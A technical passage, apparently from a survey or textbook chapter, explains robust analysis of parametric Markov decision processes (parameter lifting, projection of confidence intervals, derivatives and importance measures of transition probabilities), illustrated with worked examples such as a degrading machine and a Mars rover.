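The pieces need not be equally wide. Suppose the crew wants to show that the trip succeeds with probability at least 0.225. With four pieces, the middle two already meet this target. Splitting only the outer two raises their bounds to at least 0.23, so six pieces are enough.

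Each piece is fairly easy to analyse. If the transition probabilities are linear in the parameter, the worst value of each copy is at one end of the piece. For a fixed policy, the relaxed problem is then an ordinary MDP in which the adversary chooses between the two ends in each state. If a state has several parameters, the adversary chooses among the corners of a box.

The main computational burden is the number of pieces. Dividing each range into eight gives 8 pieces for one parameter but more than a billion for ten. Splitting only where necessary reduces the number, but not always enough. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) generalises the method and aims for tighter approximations for parametric Markov chains.

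### Projecting data onto the shared parameters

Splitting starts from a known range for each parameter, but analysts usually observe transitions and not the parameters themselves. Schnitzer and colleagues show how to combine data from transitions with different formulas. They first pool the counts for transitions with identical formulas and compute a confidence interval for each formula f, as in the section on building uncertainty sets. They then keep only the parameter values that agree with all the intervals:

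U = {θ : l_f ≤ f(θ) ≤ h_f for every formula f}.

If all the intervals are correct, the true parameters lie in U. The intervals are all correct with probability at least 1 − δ, so the worst case over U has the same guarantee as the worst case over the original intervals.

For example, suppose a rover's commands get through with these probabilities in three positions:

| Position | Formula | Interval from data |
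|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.2θ₁ + 0.8θ₂ | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ | 0.40 to 0.90 |

The rover has rarely visited position 3, so its interval is wide. But adding the formulas for positions 1 and 2 gives θ₁ + θ₂, which must lie between 1.2 and 1.4. The probability in position 3 is half of this sum, so it lies between 0.60 and 0.70. The interval is now a fifth as wide, without any new visits to position 3.

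#### Relaxing the exact set

Finding the worst case with one θ for the whole model is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore use rectangular sets that contain the exact set. The worst case over a larger set is at least as bad, so the guarantee remains valid.

The tightest of these relaxations lets the adversary choose a different point of U for each state-action pair. If the formulas are linear, U is a polytope and each choice is a linear program. Robust value iteration solves one such program for every state-action pair in every round. The constraints never change, so each program can start from its solution from the previous round. With few parameters, it is faster to list the corners of U once and check them all, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

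A relaxation that needs less computation finds the lowest and highest value of each formula over U and uses them as the ends of a new interval. For position 3, the interval is [0.60, 0.70]. Finding the intervals takes two linear programs per formula, all solved before value iteration starts. The result is an interval MDP, for which each round of value iteration needs only sorting. If an action has just two possible next states, this relaxation loses nothing compared with the tightest one, because one probability determines the other. With three or more, separate intervals can allow combinations of probabilities that no θ in U produces.

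The relaxation that requires the least computation finds a range for each parameter and then evaluates every formula over the resulting box. In the example, θ₁ lies between 0.73 and 0.90 and θ₂ between 0.40 and 0.57. The box ignores the relation between them, so the range for position 3 widens to between 0.57 and 0.73. The range for position 1 becomes 0.67 to 0.83, which is wider than the original interval of 0.70 to 0.80. The analyst can avoid such losses by keeping only the overlap of the two intervals. This relaxation requires two linear programs per parameter, regardless of the number of formulas.

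Schnitzer and colleagues prove that the order in these examples holds in general. The exact set lies inside the tightest relaxation, which lies inside the set with one new interval per formula. That set lies inside both the original pooled intervals and the set based on the parameter box. Neither of the last two always contains the other.

Even the tightest relaxation allows a channel to be reliable in one position and unreliable in the next. If the balloon model has a separate state for each day, the result is still 0.16 even when p is known to lie in [0.4, 0.6]. Projection narrows the adversary's choices but does not force it to make the same choice in every state, so it solves a different problem from parameter lifting.

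#### Formulas with products

Some transition probabilities contain products of parameters, in which case U is no longer a polytope. Schnitzer and colleagues replace each product with a new variable and bound it by linear inequalities called McCormick envelopes. Suppose the balloon model treats the whole trip as one step with success probability z = pq, where q = 1 − p. Since p and q are both at least 0.4, (p − 0.4)(q − 0.4) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives

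z ≥ 0.4p + 0.4q − 0.16.

Because p + q = 1, the right-hand side is 0.24, the exact minimum. Similar inequalities from the other bounds on p and q show that z is at most 0.26, slightly above the true maximum of 0.25. The lower bound was 0.16 when the model split the same trip into two steps, so merging steps that share a parameter can give much tighter bounds.

For a product of three parameters, the method first introduces a variable for the product of two and then multiplies that variable by the third. Narrower variable ranges give tighter inequalities, so the program uses the inequalities to narrow the ranges, computes new inequalities from the narrower ranges, and repeats.

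#### Gains in accuracy and costs in time

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on six types of model at 99.9% confidence, using 100,000 simulated runs of each model with random actions. They then computed the lowest and highest possible values of the policy that was optimal in the true model. The table gives the gap between these bounds as a fraction of the true value, followed by the total running time.

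| Model | States | Pooled intervals | Parameter box | Interval per formula | Tightest relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 294,458 | 0.36 (688 s) | 0.47 (878 s) | 0.12 (883 s) | 0.09 (4,464 s) |
| Betting game | 93,825 | 3.98 (25 s) | 0.15 (38 s) | 0.15 (53 s) | 0.15 (38 s) |
| Engagement | 1,994 | 0.26 (5 s) | 127 (4 s) | 0.12 (1 s) | 0.12 (2 s) |
| Mars rover | 191,868 | 1.59 (92 s) | 1.31 (137 s) | 0.05 (115 s) | over 2 hours |
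| Parallel betting | 151,556 | 3.39 (21 s) | 0.22 (666 s) | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |

The Mars rover example shows how much the projection can matter. With pooled intervals, the guaranteed probability of completing the mission was 0, so the analysis was useless. Computing a new interval for each formula raised the guarantee to 0.488 and took only 23 seconds longer. The tightest relaxation did not finish because it had to solve linear programs throughout value iteration.

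In the aircraft model, the tightest relaxation finished, but it took five times as long as computing an interval for each formula and reduced the gap only from 0.12 to 0.09. It was fast in the betting game because that model has only two parameters, so the program could list the corners of U.

Computing an interval for each formula becomes impractical when there are too many formulas. The parallel betting model has 185,209, which would require about 370,000 linear programs. The parameter box needs only six linear programs, because the model has three parameters. But the box can give very loose bounds. In the engagement model, it gave an upper bound of 5,422 for a value that pooled intervals had already shown to be at most 49.3.

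Schnitzer and colleagues also tested the method while a program was still collecting data. The program rebuilt the uncertainty set whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair doubled. It then collected more data using the policy that would be best under the most favourable probabilities. The program needed up to ten times fewer runs to reach the same guarantee with the tightest relaxation than with pooled intervals. Using one interval per formula did almost as well as the tightest relaxation.

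In all these tests, the data were simulated with exactly the formulas that the analysis assumed. A real channel might also lose reliability in dust storms, which the rover's formula ignores. If the resulting intervals are inconsistent, U is empty, and the analyst can go back to the original intervals. If they happen to overlap, U may be small and exclude the true behaviour without warning.

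## Derivatives with respect to transition probabilities, and rankings of parameters

All the methods described so far compute a worst case over a set of models. The other question is which uncertain parameter affects the value most, and answering it starts with the derivatives of the nominal model.

### The derivative of a Markov chain's value

For a fixed policy, the values satisfy

V = ρ + LV,

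where, as before, ρ lists the expected one-step rewards and L holds the transition probabilities. A final state has no further transitions, so its row in L is zero and its value is just its reward, which is 1 for failure and 0 for a finished task. Suppose some entries of L depend on a parameter θ, and write ∂ for the derivative with respect to θ. The product rule gives

∂V = (∂L)V + L ∂V, and therefore ∂V = (I − L)⁻¹(∂L)V.

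If the rewards also depend on θ, the analyst adds ∂ρ to (∂L)V. With discounting, γL replaces L.

The original equation has the solution V = (I − L)⁻¹ρ, so the derivative has the same form as the value, with (∂L)V in place of the rewards. It is the expected total reward in the same chain if each visit to a state s earned Σ ∂L(s, s′)V(s′). Suppose that raising θ moves probability in state s from next state j to next state i. Each visit then earns V(i) − V(j), so

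derivative = expected visits to s × [V(i) − V(j)].

A transition probability therefore has a large effect if the system often visits the state where the transition starts and the possible next states differ a lot in value.

In the machine example, the machine visits normal operation an average of 1/(1 − ar), or 1.087, times per task, and the degraded state a tenth as often. Raising a moves probability from a finished task, where the chance of failure is 0, to the degraded state, where it is 0.217. Raising r moves probability from failure to normal operation, where the chance of failure is 0.022.

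| Parameter | Expected visits | Difference in value | Derivative | Half-width of range | Derivative × half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.087 | 0.217 | 0.236 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| r | 0.109 | −0.978 | −0.106 | 0.15 | −0.016 |

A rise of 0.01 in a adds about 24 failures per 10,000 tasks, while a fall of 0.01 in r adds about 11, so a ranks higher by derivative. But the engineer knows a to within 0.05 and r only to within 0.15. Multiplying each derivative by the half-width of its parameter's range ranks r higher, so the engineer should probably record more repairs first.

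The same reversal occurs in the example of the vehicle that slips on different types of terrain. Badings and colleagues calculated how the expected number of steps in a delivery depends on each terrain type's slip probability. The table adds 90% Hoeffding margins for their sample sizes.

| Terrain | Estimated slip probability | Samples | Derivative | Margin | Derivative × margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
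| 1 | 0.50 | 12 | 16.00 | 0.35 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 36 | 2.93 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 30 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 60 | 22.96 | 0.16 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 22 | 8.59 | 0.26 | 2.2 |

Terrain 4 has the largest derivative, but it also has the most samples. Terrain 1 ranks first when the ranking also accounts for the margins, and Badings and colleagues also choose terrain 1, using derivatives of the worst-case travel time. Terrain 3 has a derivative of zero because the vehicle's route never crosses it.

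The visits rule explains the size of these numbers. On average, the vehicle needs two attempts to leave a cell on terrain 1, and a slip leaves it with two more steps to go than a successful move does. Each cell therefore contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to the derivative, and 16.00 matches a route through four such cells.

The true slip probability on terrain 1 is 0.25, half the estimate. The derivative predicts that correcting this error shortens the trip by 4 steps, but the actual reduction is only 2.7. The reduction is smaller because a vehicle needs 1/(1 − v) attempts on average to leave a cell with slip probability v, and this curve flattens as v falls.

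When several states share a parameter, the derivative is the sum of their contributions, which can cancel. The balloon from the previous section completes its round trip with probability p(1 − p), where p is the probability of an east wind. At p = 0.5, raising p helps on the first day, contributing 1 × 0.5, but hurts on the second day, which the balloon reaches half the time, contributing 0.5 × (−1). The derivative is therefore zero, even though the trip's success depends on the wind.

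### One extra solve for every parameter

The expected visits in the formula for ∂V depend only on the starting state and the nominal probabilities, so they are the same for every parameter. We can therefore compute them once rather than solve a new linear system for each parameter. With 1,000 parameters, solving separately would take 1,001 systems, including the one for V.

To find them, let η(s) be the expected number of visits to s. The process visits s if it starts there or moves there from another state, so

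η(s) = start(s) + Σ η(q)L(q, s), where the sum is over all states q.

Here start(s) is the probability of starting in s. In matrix form, (I − Lᵀ)η = start, which has the same matrix as the equation for V, except that rows and columns have swapped places. In the machine example, with m visits to normal operation and d visits to the degraded state, the equations are

m = 1 + 0.8d

d = 0.1m

and the solution is m = 1.087 and d = 0.109. The derivative for any parameter is then

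Σ η(s) · ∂L(s, s′) · V(s′), where the sum is over all transitions that depend on the parameter.

Two linear systems are therefore enough for any number of parameters. The transposed system gives the derivatives for one starting state or one distribution of starting states. Solving a separate system for each parameter gives its derivative for every starting state, which is useful when there are few parameters and many starting states.

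Badings and colleagues derive a formula that contains the vector of visits, but their algorithm solves a new system of equations for each parameter. Because this takes too long with thousands of parameters, they also give a linear program that finds the k parameters with the largest derivatives without computing the other derivatives. In their tests, solving this program was orders of magnitude faster than computing every derivative separately.

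#### Which probability falls when another rises

The transition probabilities out of a state must sum to 1, so if one rises, at least one other must fall. With two possible next states, the other probability falls by the same amount, but with three, the analyst has to specify which ones fall.

The derivative with respect to a single transition probability depends on how the other probabilities change to keep the sum at 1, and even its sign can vary. Suppose an action leads to next states worth 10, 4 and 0 with probabilities 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. Raising the middle probability by 0.01 lowers the expected next-state value by 0.06 if the extra probability comes from the best state, but raises it by 0.04 if it comes from the worst. If the other two probabilities shrink in proportion, the expected value falls by about 0.018.

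Kern and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by specifying a complete alternative model Q. They replace the nominal model P with the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ and differentiate with respect to ε at ε = 0. The probabilities in the mixture automatically sum to 1. Q can also contain transitions that are impossible in P, so the derivative can measure the effect of adding an unlikely event to the model.

#### Where no derivative exists

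The probability of eventually reaching a state may not have a derivative where a transition disappears. Suppose each test run by the device that repeats a test until it succeeds has probability q of success. The probability of eventual success is 1 for any q above zero, but 0 when q is zero. The derivative at q = 0.001 is 0, so it does not reveal this jump.

Badings and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming graph preservation. With a deadline of 100 tests, the probability of success is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰. This function has no jump, and its derivative at q = 0.001 is about 91.

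### When the best policy changes

So far the policy was fixed. In an MDP, the decision maker can respond to a change in the probabilities by choosing different actions, but this usually doesn't affect the derivative of the optimal value. A finite MDP has finitely many memoryless deterministic policies. If one of them is strictly better than all the others in the nominal model, it stays better for all small enough changes. The optimal value then equals that policy's value near the nominal model, so both have the same derivative.

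The optimal value can have a kink where two policies tie. The machine's first repair succeeds with probability r = 0.80, and the second with probability 0.78. As r falls to 0.78, the optimal probability of failure rises at a rate of about 0.106. Below 0.78, the operator should use the second repair, and the optimal probability of failure stays at 2.39%. The slope therefore changes from −0.106 to 0 after r falls by only 0.02, while the plausible range for r extends 0.15 below the nominal value.

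If r falls to 0.65, the nominal derivative gives a predicted failure probability of 3.77%. This is close to the actual 3.74% if the operator doesn't know about the fall and continues with the first repair, but an operator who knows switches repairs and lowers the probability to 2.39%. The relevant calculation therefore depends on whether anyone would notice the change in time to respond.

The derivative with respect to the second repair's recovery probability is zero because the best policy never uses that repair. But if this probability rose by slightly more than 0.02, the second repair would become the better one. If the probability were 0.81, the top of its range, using the second repair would reduce the failure probability from 2.17% to 2.07%. A ranking by derivatives therefore gives no reason to collect data on an action that currently looks second best, even if it is very close to being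 the best.

#### The derivative of the optimal value

Kern and colleagues prove that, for MDPs with a fixed number of steps, the derivative of the optimal value in the direction of Q is the largest derivative among the policies that are optimal in the nominal model. For costs or failure probabilities, it is the smallest. If only one policy is optimal, the derivative of the optimal value equals that policy's derivative.

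The machine's minimum failure probability has a kink where both repairs succeed with probability 0.78, and both policies are optimal there. If r rises from this point, the failure probability changes at a rate of −0.106 under the first repair and 0 under the second, so the directional derivative of the minimum is the smaller rate, −0.106. If r falls, the rates are 0.106 and 0, so the directional derivative is 0. If the minimum had an ordinary derivative at this point, the two directional derivatives would have the same size and opposite signs.

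For a fixed policy, Kern and colleagues calculate the derivative backwards from the last step, where it is zero. For each state at each earlier step, they multiply the change in each next state's probability by that next state's value, add up these products, and then add the expected derivative in the next state. This solves the same equation, ∂V = (∂L)V + L ∂V, one step at a time.

One of their examples is a shop that manages its stock over three periods. It can hold up to four units, earns 8 for each unit sold, and pays 4 per order, 2 per unit ordered and 1 per unit held. Demand in each period is 1, 2 or 3 units, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. Starting with no stock, the best ordering policy has an expected profit of 16.53.

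Kern and colleagues then gave a small probability ε to a demand that the model had treated as impossible. The derivative is −34.09 for a demand of 0 and 16.03 for a demand of 4. A 1% chance of no demand in each period therefore costs the shop about 0.34, while a 1% chance of a demand of 4 brings in about 0.16, so the shop should be more concerned about whether demand could be 0 than whether it could be 4.

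These figures apply only to small probabilities. If demand were certain to be zero, the derivative would predict a loss of about 17.6, but the unchanged policy would lose 28. A manager who knew there would be no demand would order nothing and break even.

In another example, an investor divides money between a bond and a share every month for a year. At every level of risk aversion compared, a small chance that the share loses half its value in one month hurt the investor more than an equal chance of a 50% gain helped. More cautious investors were less sensitive to these jumps because they held less of the share. When the bond pays at least the share's expected return, the investor holds no shares and the derivative is zero, as it is for the unused repair in the machine example.

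#### The distance to the next switch

Hopp (1988), in *Sensitivity analysis in discrete dynamic programming*, derived lower bounds on how far the parameters of later stages must change before the best first decision changes. These bounds give ranges of rewards within which the first decision is certain to remain best.

A bound on how much the values of future states change can guarantee that the best action stays the best. Suppose the best action beats the runner-up by 3 units and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. If no future state's value changes by more than d, the best action loses at most 0.9d and the runner-up gains at most 0.9d. The gap shrinks by at most 1.8d, so the decision can't change unless d is at least 3/1.8 ≈ 1.67. The change needed may be much larger, because the same future state often affects both actions in the same direction.

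*Sensitivity Analysis in Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Reward Parameters* instead computes the exact range over which a policy stays optimal, and allows the uncertain rewards of different states and actions to depend on each other. For the machine, the first repair is best as long as r is above 0.78. The operator can use the derivative to find the effect of a small error in r, and the distance from the estimated r to 0.78 to find how large an error would make the chosen repair the wrong one.

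### Importance measures in reliability engineering

Importance measures in reliability engineering are usually based on a static model, in which each component either works or has failed by the end of a mission, and the set of failed components determines whether the system works.

A component is critical if the system works when the component works and fails when it fails, given the condition of all the others. Its Birnbaum importance is the probability that it is critical. As Borgonovo and Smith (2025), in *Importance Measures from Complex Reliability Simulations*, point out, this equals a partial derivative if components fail independently. Let h₁ be the system's reliability if the component is certain to work and h₀ its reliability if the component is certain to fail. If the component works with probability p, the system's reliability is

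h = p·h₁ + (1 − p)·h₀,

and its derivative with respect to p is h₁ − h₀, the probability that the component is critical.

The reliability is linear in each p, so a component's Birnbaum importance does not depend on its own reliability. A Markov chain with a loop lacks this property. For the machine, the derivative with respect to a is (1 − r)/(1 − ar)², which grows with a because a machine that degrades more often goes through the loop more often.

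Other measures are based on different changes. Borgonovo and Smith compare these measures for a system with two parallel lines, each with a pump and a valve. A line fails if either of its components fails, and the system fails if both lines fail. Pumps fail at a rate of 0.003 per hour and valves at 0.002, and the mission lasts 24 hours.

| Measure | Meaning | Each pump | Each valve |
|---|---|---|---|
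| Birnbaum | Probability that the component is critical | 0.108 | 0.105 |
| Risk achievement worth | Factor by which risk rises if the component has failed | 8.84 | 8.84 |
| Risk reduction worth | Factor by which risk falls if the component never fails | 2.41 | 1.63 |
| Fussell–Vesely | Probability that the component has failed, given a system failure | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Barlow–Proschan | Probability that the component's failure causes the system to fail | 0.30 | 0.20 |

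The Birnbaum values come from Borgonovo and Smith's formula. Their printed table gives 0.116 for all four components, which is the result of leaving out the products of failure probabilities.

A pump and a valve occupy equivalent positions, so the certain failure of either is equally bad and their risk achievement worth is the same. This measure suits a manager deciding which components must stay in service. Risk reduction worth is more useful to a designer with money for better parts, and it is higher for the pumps because they fail more often.

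#### Shares of a total change

The differential importance measure, which Borgonovo and Apostolakis introduced in 2001, makes the assumed changes explicit. The analyst chooses a change for every parameter, multiplies it by the parameter's derivative, and divides each product by the sum of all the products. The result is the parameter's share of the total first-order change.

The shares for the machine depend heavily on the chosen changes in a and r. In the table, a rises and r falls, which is the harmful direction for each.

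| Change | Share of a | Share of r |
|---|---|---|
| Same absolute change in a and r | 69% | 31% |
| Same percentage change in a and r | 22% | 78% |
| Same percentage change in a and 1 − r | 53% | 47% |
| Half the plausible range of each | 43% | 57% |

Borgonovo (2012), in *The Reliability Importance of Components and Prime Implicants*, notes that anyone who ranks components by Birnbaum importance implicitly assumes equal absolute changes. Equal percentage changes give the same ranking as the Fussell–Vesely measure and the related criticality measure. Percentages can also mislead, because a 10% change is 0.08 for the recovery probability but only 0.02 for the probability of a failed repair, and which of the machine's parameters ranks first depends on which of these two probabilities is used.

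The share of a group of components is the sum of their individual shares, so the analyst doesn't have to run the model again for each group when a new maintenance programme affects many components at once. But the effects of the changes can partly cancel. If a and r rise by the same amount, their shares are 182% and −82%, which are hard to interpret as importance.

#### Markov models with repairs and dependencies

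Measures for static systems don't carry over directly to systems whose components affect each other. A spare may start running only when the main unit fails, or two units may share a load, so one works harder after the other fails. *Reliability importance analysis of Markovian systems at steady state using perturbation analysis*, by Do Van, Barros and Berenguer (2008), treats such systems as Markov chains and differentiates their performance in any chosen direction. The direction may be one failure or repair rate, the rates of a group of components, or an arbitrary change in the transition rates.

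In *From differential to difference importance measures for Markov reliability models*, Do Van, Barros and Bérenguer (2010) used such directional derivatives to extend the differential importance measure to Markov models. The measure gives the share of the total change that comes from a component, a state, or a group of either. They also estimated it from a single long run of the process. *Differential Importance Measure of Markov Models Using Perturbation Analysis* applies the same idea to operating data.

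These studies concern long-run performance, such as a system's availability, which is the fraction of time it works. A repairable system never reaches a final state, so the expected number of visits to a state would be infinite. The visits rule still holds if the fraction of time in a state replaces the number of visits, and the lasting difference in total reward between two starting states replaces the difference in value.

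For example, suppose a component runs for 100 hours on average before it fails and takes 10 hours on average to repair. Its failure rate is 0.01 per hour, its repair rate is 0.1 per hour, and its availability is 0.909. Starting in the failed state instead of the working state reduces total working time by 9.09 hours in the long run. The derivative of availability with respect to the failure rate is therefore 0.909 × (−9.09), or −8.26. For the repair rate it is 0.091 × 9.09, or 0.83. Per unit of change, the failure rate has ten times the effect of the repair rate, but equal percentage changes in the two rates have effects of equal size. Since one rate is ten times the other, the percentage comparison is usually more informative.

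#### Interactions between parameters

Repairs matter more if the machine degrades more often, so the effects of a and r depend on each other. First-order measures miss this dependence because they add up the parameters' separate effects. The mixed second derivative with respect to a and r measures it. Reliability engineers call this derivative joint importance, and *Joint Availability Importance on Markov Model* considers it for pairs of parameters in repairable systems.

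Joint importance measures only the interaction between two components, so a pair can be very important and still have a joint importance of zero. Borgonovo's total-order measure combines a component's own effect with all its interactions. It is the share of the total change that disappears if only that component keeps its old value.

Suppose a rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and r falls from 0.80 to 0.65. The failure probability then rises by 3.64 percentage points. Changing a alone adds 1.24 points, and changing r alone adds 1.57. The remaining 0.84 points, the interaction, arise only when both change. The total-order share is 57% for a and 66% for r. These add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

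For static systems with independent components, Borgonovo proves that a finite number of derivatives gives the total change in reliability exactly, because the system's reliability is linear in each component's reliability. For a Markov chain with loops, the series of derivatives is generally infinite, but solving the model again with one parameter at its old value still gives that parameter's share of the change. *New Results on the Differential Importance Measures of Markovian Systems* gives a formula for the total change in availability when several parameters change at once.

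Variance-based measures, often called Sobol indices, account for the whole range of plausible parameter values. The analyst gives each parameter a probability distribution and computes the variance of the result. A parameter's first-order index is the share of this variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned its exact value. Its total index is the share that would remain, on average, if the analyst learned the exact values of all the other parameters. The difference between the two indices comes from the parameter's interactions with the others.

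If the machine's parameters a and r are independent and all values in their ranges are equally likely, r alone accounts for about 61% of the variance, a alone for 33%, and their interaction for 6%. The interaction's share is smaller than the 23% of the change it made up in the previous calculation because the two parameters are rarely both near their worst values.

Variance-based measures can also detect effects that a derivative misses. For example, the balloon's success probability has a derivative of zero at p = 0.5, but all of its variance comes from p. But these measures require the analyst to supply distributions that the data may not support, and to solve the model for many combinations of values instead of one.

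### Estimating derivatives from simulated runs

Solving even two linear systems may be infeasible if the model has more states than a computer can store. In *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains*, Gall, Hasuo and Seiller (2026) estimate the derivatives from simulated runs, without building the matrix L.

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its transitions. The derivative of a product is awkward, but the derivative of its logarithm is a sum with one term, ∂p/p, for each transition. Since ∂p = p · (∂p/p), the derivative of an expected reward is

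∂E[reward] = E[reward × sum of ∂p/p over the run].

The program simulates a run, adds up ∂p/p over its transitions, multiplies the sum by the final reward, and averages the results over many runs. The same runs give derivative estimates for all parameters.

In the machine example, the reward is 1 for a failure and 0 for a finished task, so only runs that end in failure contribute. Each degradation adds 1/a = 10 to the sum for a. For r, each recovery adds 1/r = 1.25 and the final failure adds −1/(1 − r) = −5. If the machine degrades once and then fails, the run contributes 10 for a and −5 for r. If the machine recovers once, degrades again and then fails, the run contributes 20 and −3.75. The averages over all runs are 0.236 and −0.106, the same derivatives as before. With 100,000 runs, the standard error is about 2% of each derivative.

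#### When the estimates are unbiased

Gall and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, under two conditions. First, every run must end with probability 1 and the expected length must be bounded, so that the derivative can be taken inside the sum over all runs. Second, any transition with probability zero must also have a derivative of zero.

The machine violates the second condition at a = 0. The true derivative there is 0.2, because one in five degraded machines fails at the first repair. But simulated machines never degrade, so every run ends in success and the estimate is 0. This form of sampling therefore can't replace the method of Kern and colleagues for predicting what happens if an impossible event becomes possible. The linear equations can still predict this, because they include the value of the degraded state even if the machine never reaches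 it.

#### Comparison with linear solvers

Gall and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated chains. With 100,000 runs, the estimated vector of derivatives differed from the exact one by 5.0% of its length on average, and the cosine of the angle between them was 0.998. In tests with up to 260,000 states, a million runs reduced the error to 1.3%. At the largest size, a direct linear solver took more than 200 seconds. Sampling time, which depends on the length of the runs rather than the number of states, grew much more slowly.

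They also used the derivatives to search for parameter values that maximise the expected reward, in 100 models with 5,000 states and 100 parameters each. Within the 100-second limit, the exact solvers completed only a few steps and improved the reward very little. Sampling did far better, and as few as 10 or 100 runs per step gave the fastest early progress, because a search can tolerate errors in individual steps. Ranking parameters takes more runs, since errors may put two similar parameters in the wrong order.

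The comparison may overstate the advantage of sampling, because the exact solvers used the formula with a separate right-hand side for each parameter. Gall and colleagues do not mention a version that solves the transposed system, which for 100 parameters needs 2 linear solves instead of 101. That version would still have to store the whole matrix, however, and sampling also works for models with infinitely many states, where no such matrix exists. In two models with continuous states, a search that used sampled derivatives reached the known optimum.

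Sampling works poorly when failures are rare. If a system fails once in a million runs, about nine out of ten batches of 100,000 runs contain no failure, and those batches give an estimate of zero for every derivative. A common remedy is to simulate rare transitions more often than they occur and give those runs less weight. Gall and colleagues tried a crude version that chose all possible next states with equal probability. It was sometimes slightly more accurate with very few runs, perhaps because it sampled rare but influential paths early, but its accuracy soon stopped improving.

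## Derivatives of the worst-case value

The derivatives in the previous section describe the nominal model. An engineer who has to guarantee a worst case needs instead the derivative of the worst-case value with respect to the size of the uncertainty set.

For the machine with its first repair, the adversary sets a to its upper limit h = 0.15 and r to its lower limit l = 0.65. The worst-case failure probability is therefore

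F = h(1 − l) / (1 − hl) = 5.82%,

and we can differentiate it with respect to each limit.

| Limit | Current value | Derivative of the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit of a | 0.15 | 0.430 |
| Lower limit of a | 0.05 | 0 |
| Lower limit of r | 0.65 | −0.157 |
| Upper limit of r | 0.95 | 0 |

Lowering the upper limit of a by 0.01 reduces the worst case to 5.39%, and raising the lower limit of r by 0.01 reduces it to 5.66%, as the derivatives predict. Small changes in the other two limits have no effect, because the adversary doesn't use them. The worst-case derivatives are larger in magnitude than the nominal ones, 0.236 and −0.106, because the machine degrades more often in the worst-case model, and a degraded machine fails 39% of the time instead of 22%.

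### From active constraints to derivatives

In most models, the worst-case value has no short formula. Badings and colleagues give a general method for Markov chains in which each state s has its own polytope {p : Aₛp ≤ bₛ} of possible distributions over next states, and the entries of Aₛ and bₛ depend on parameters. Several states may share a parameter, such as the upper limit on the probability of slipping, but the adversary still chooses a distribution separately in each state.

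The method starts from the dual linear program for the robust value. As before, duality replaces the adversary's minimum in each state with a maximum over a number λₛ and a list yₛ that has one entry for each inequality. Putting all the states together gives one program:

maximise Σ start(s)V(s) subject to, for every state s that is not final,

V(s) = ρ(s) + λₛ − bₛ·yₛ,

λₛ − (Aₛᵀyₛ)(s′) = V(s′) for every next state s′, and yₛ ≥ 0.

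A positive entry of yₛ means that the corresponding constraint is active, so it holds with equality at the worst distribution and prevents the adversary from lowering the value further. The entry is the rate at which the adversary's minimum would fall if the analyst loosened that constraint. This is a standard result for linear programs. *Linear programming sensitivity measured by the optimal value worst-case analysis* (2023) states it for programs with a single, nondegenerate optimum, where the entries of the dual solution are the derivatives of the optimal value with respect to the right-hand sides of the constraints.

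Badings and colleagues then drop every inactive constraint. For an action with n next states, n − 1 active constraints and the condition that the probabilities sum to 1 determine the worst distribution exactly. This leaves a system of equations in place of the linear program. Differentiating these equations with the product rule gives another linear system, whose unknowns are the derivatives of V, y and λ with respect to one parameter. If the matrix of this system is invertible, the derivative of the robust value exists and solving the system gives it.

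We can eliminate y and λ from the differentiated equations, which leaves

∂V(s) = direct effect in s + Σ p\*(s′) ∂V(s′),

where p\* is the worst distribution in state s. The direct effect is the change in the adversary's minimum in that state alone, with the values of the next states held fixed. This equation has the same form as the one for an ordinary Markov chain, so the visits rule from the previous section still applies: the derivative is the expected number of visits to each state times the direct effect there, added up over all states. The visits must come from the worst-case model.

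For the machine, the sensitivity per visit to the upper limit of a is 0.388, the difference between the failure probabilities of a degraded machine and a finished task. The worst-case machine visits normal operation an average of 1.108 times per task, so the derivative has magnitude 1.108 × 0.388 = 0.430. For the lower limit of r, the sensitivity per visit is 0.942 and the machine visits the degraded state an average of 0.166 times, which gives a derivative of magnitude 0.157.

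### Where the derivative may not exist

With three possible next states, each distribution over them is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty of reaching one state. Each limit on a probability is a straight line across the triangle, and these lines enclose the uncertainty set. The values of the next states define a direction, and the adversary moves as far as it can in that direction within the set, normally to a corner where two lines cross.

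In the earlier example, the next states were worth 10, 4 and 0, and their probabilities lay in [0.2, 0.5], [0.3, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.4]. The adversary chooses (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which puts the best state at its lower limit and the worst at its upper limit. A small change in either limit changes these probabilities slightly. For example, raising the worst state's upper limit by 0.01 lowers the worst-case value from 3.60 to 3.56, which matches the derivative of -4 with respect to that limit.

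#### More than one worst distribution

Now suppose that the third state is also worth 4. The adversary's direction is then perpendicular to one edge of the region, and every point on that edge gives the same worst-case value, 5.2. The adversary gives the best state probability 0.2 and can divide the remaining 0.8 between the other two states in any way from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.2). Only one constraint has a positive Lagrange multiplier.

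The worst-case value may not have a derivative if a parameter also changes the values of the next states. Suppose the second state is worth 4 + θ. If θ rises above zero, the adversary gives that state its lowest allowed probability, 0.4, and the worst-case value rises at a rate of 0.4. If θ falls below zero, the adversary gives it the highest allowed probability, 0.6, and the worst-case value falls at a rate of 0.6. These slopes differ, so the worst-case value has no derivative at θ = 0.

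A tie does not always cause a kink. In the same example, raising the lower limit for the best state increases the value at a rate of 6, whichever point on the edge the adversary chooses. The condition given by Badings and colleagues is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a derivative to exist.

#### Too many active constraints

Three constraint lines can also meet at the same corner. In the earlier example with states worth 10, 4 and 0, raising the lower limit for the middle state from 0.3 to 0.4 leaves the worst distribution at (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). Three constraints are now active there, although two would be enough to determine it.

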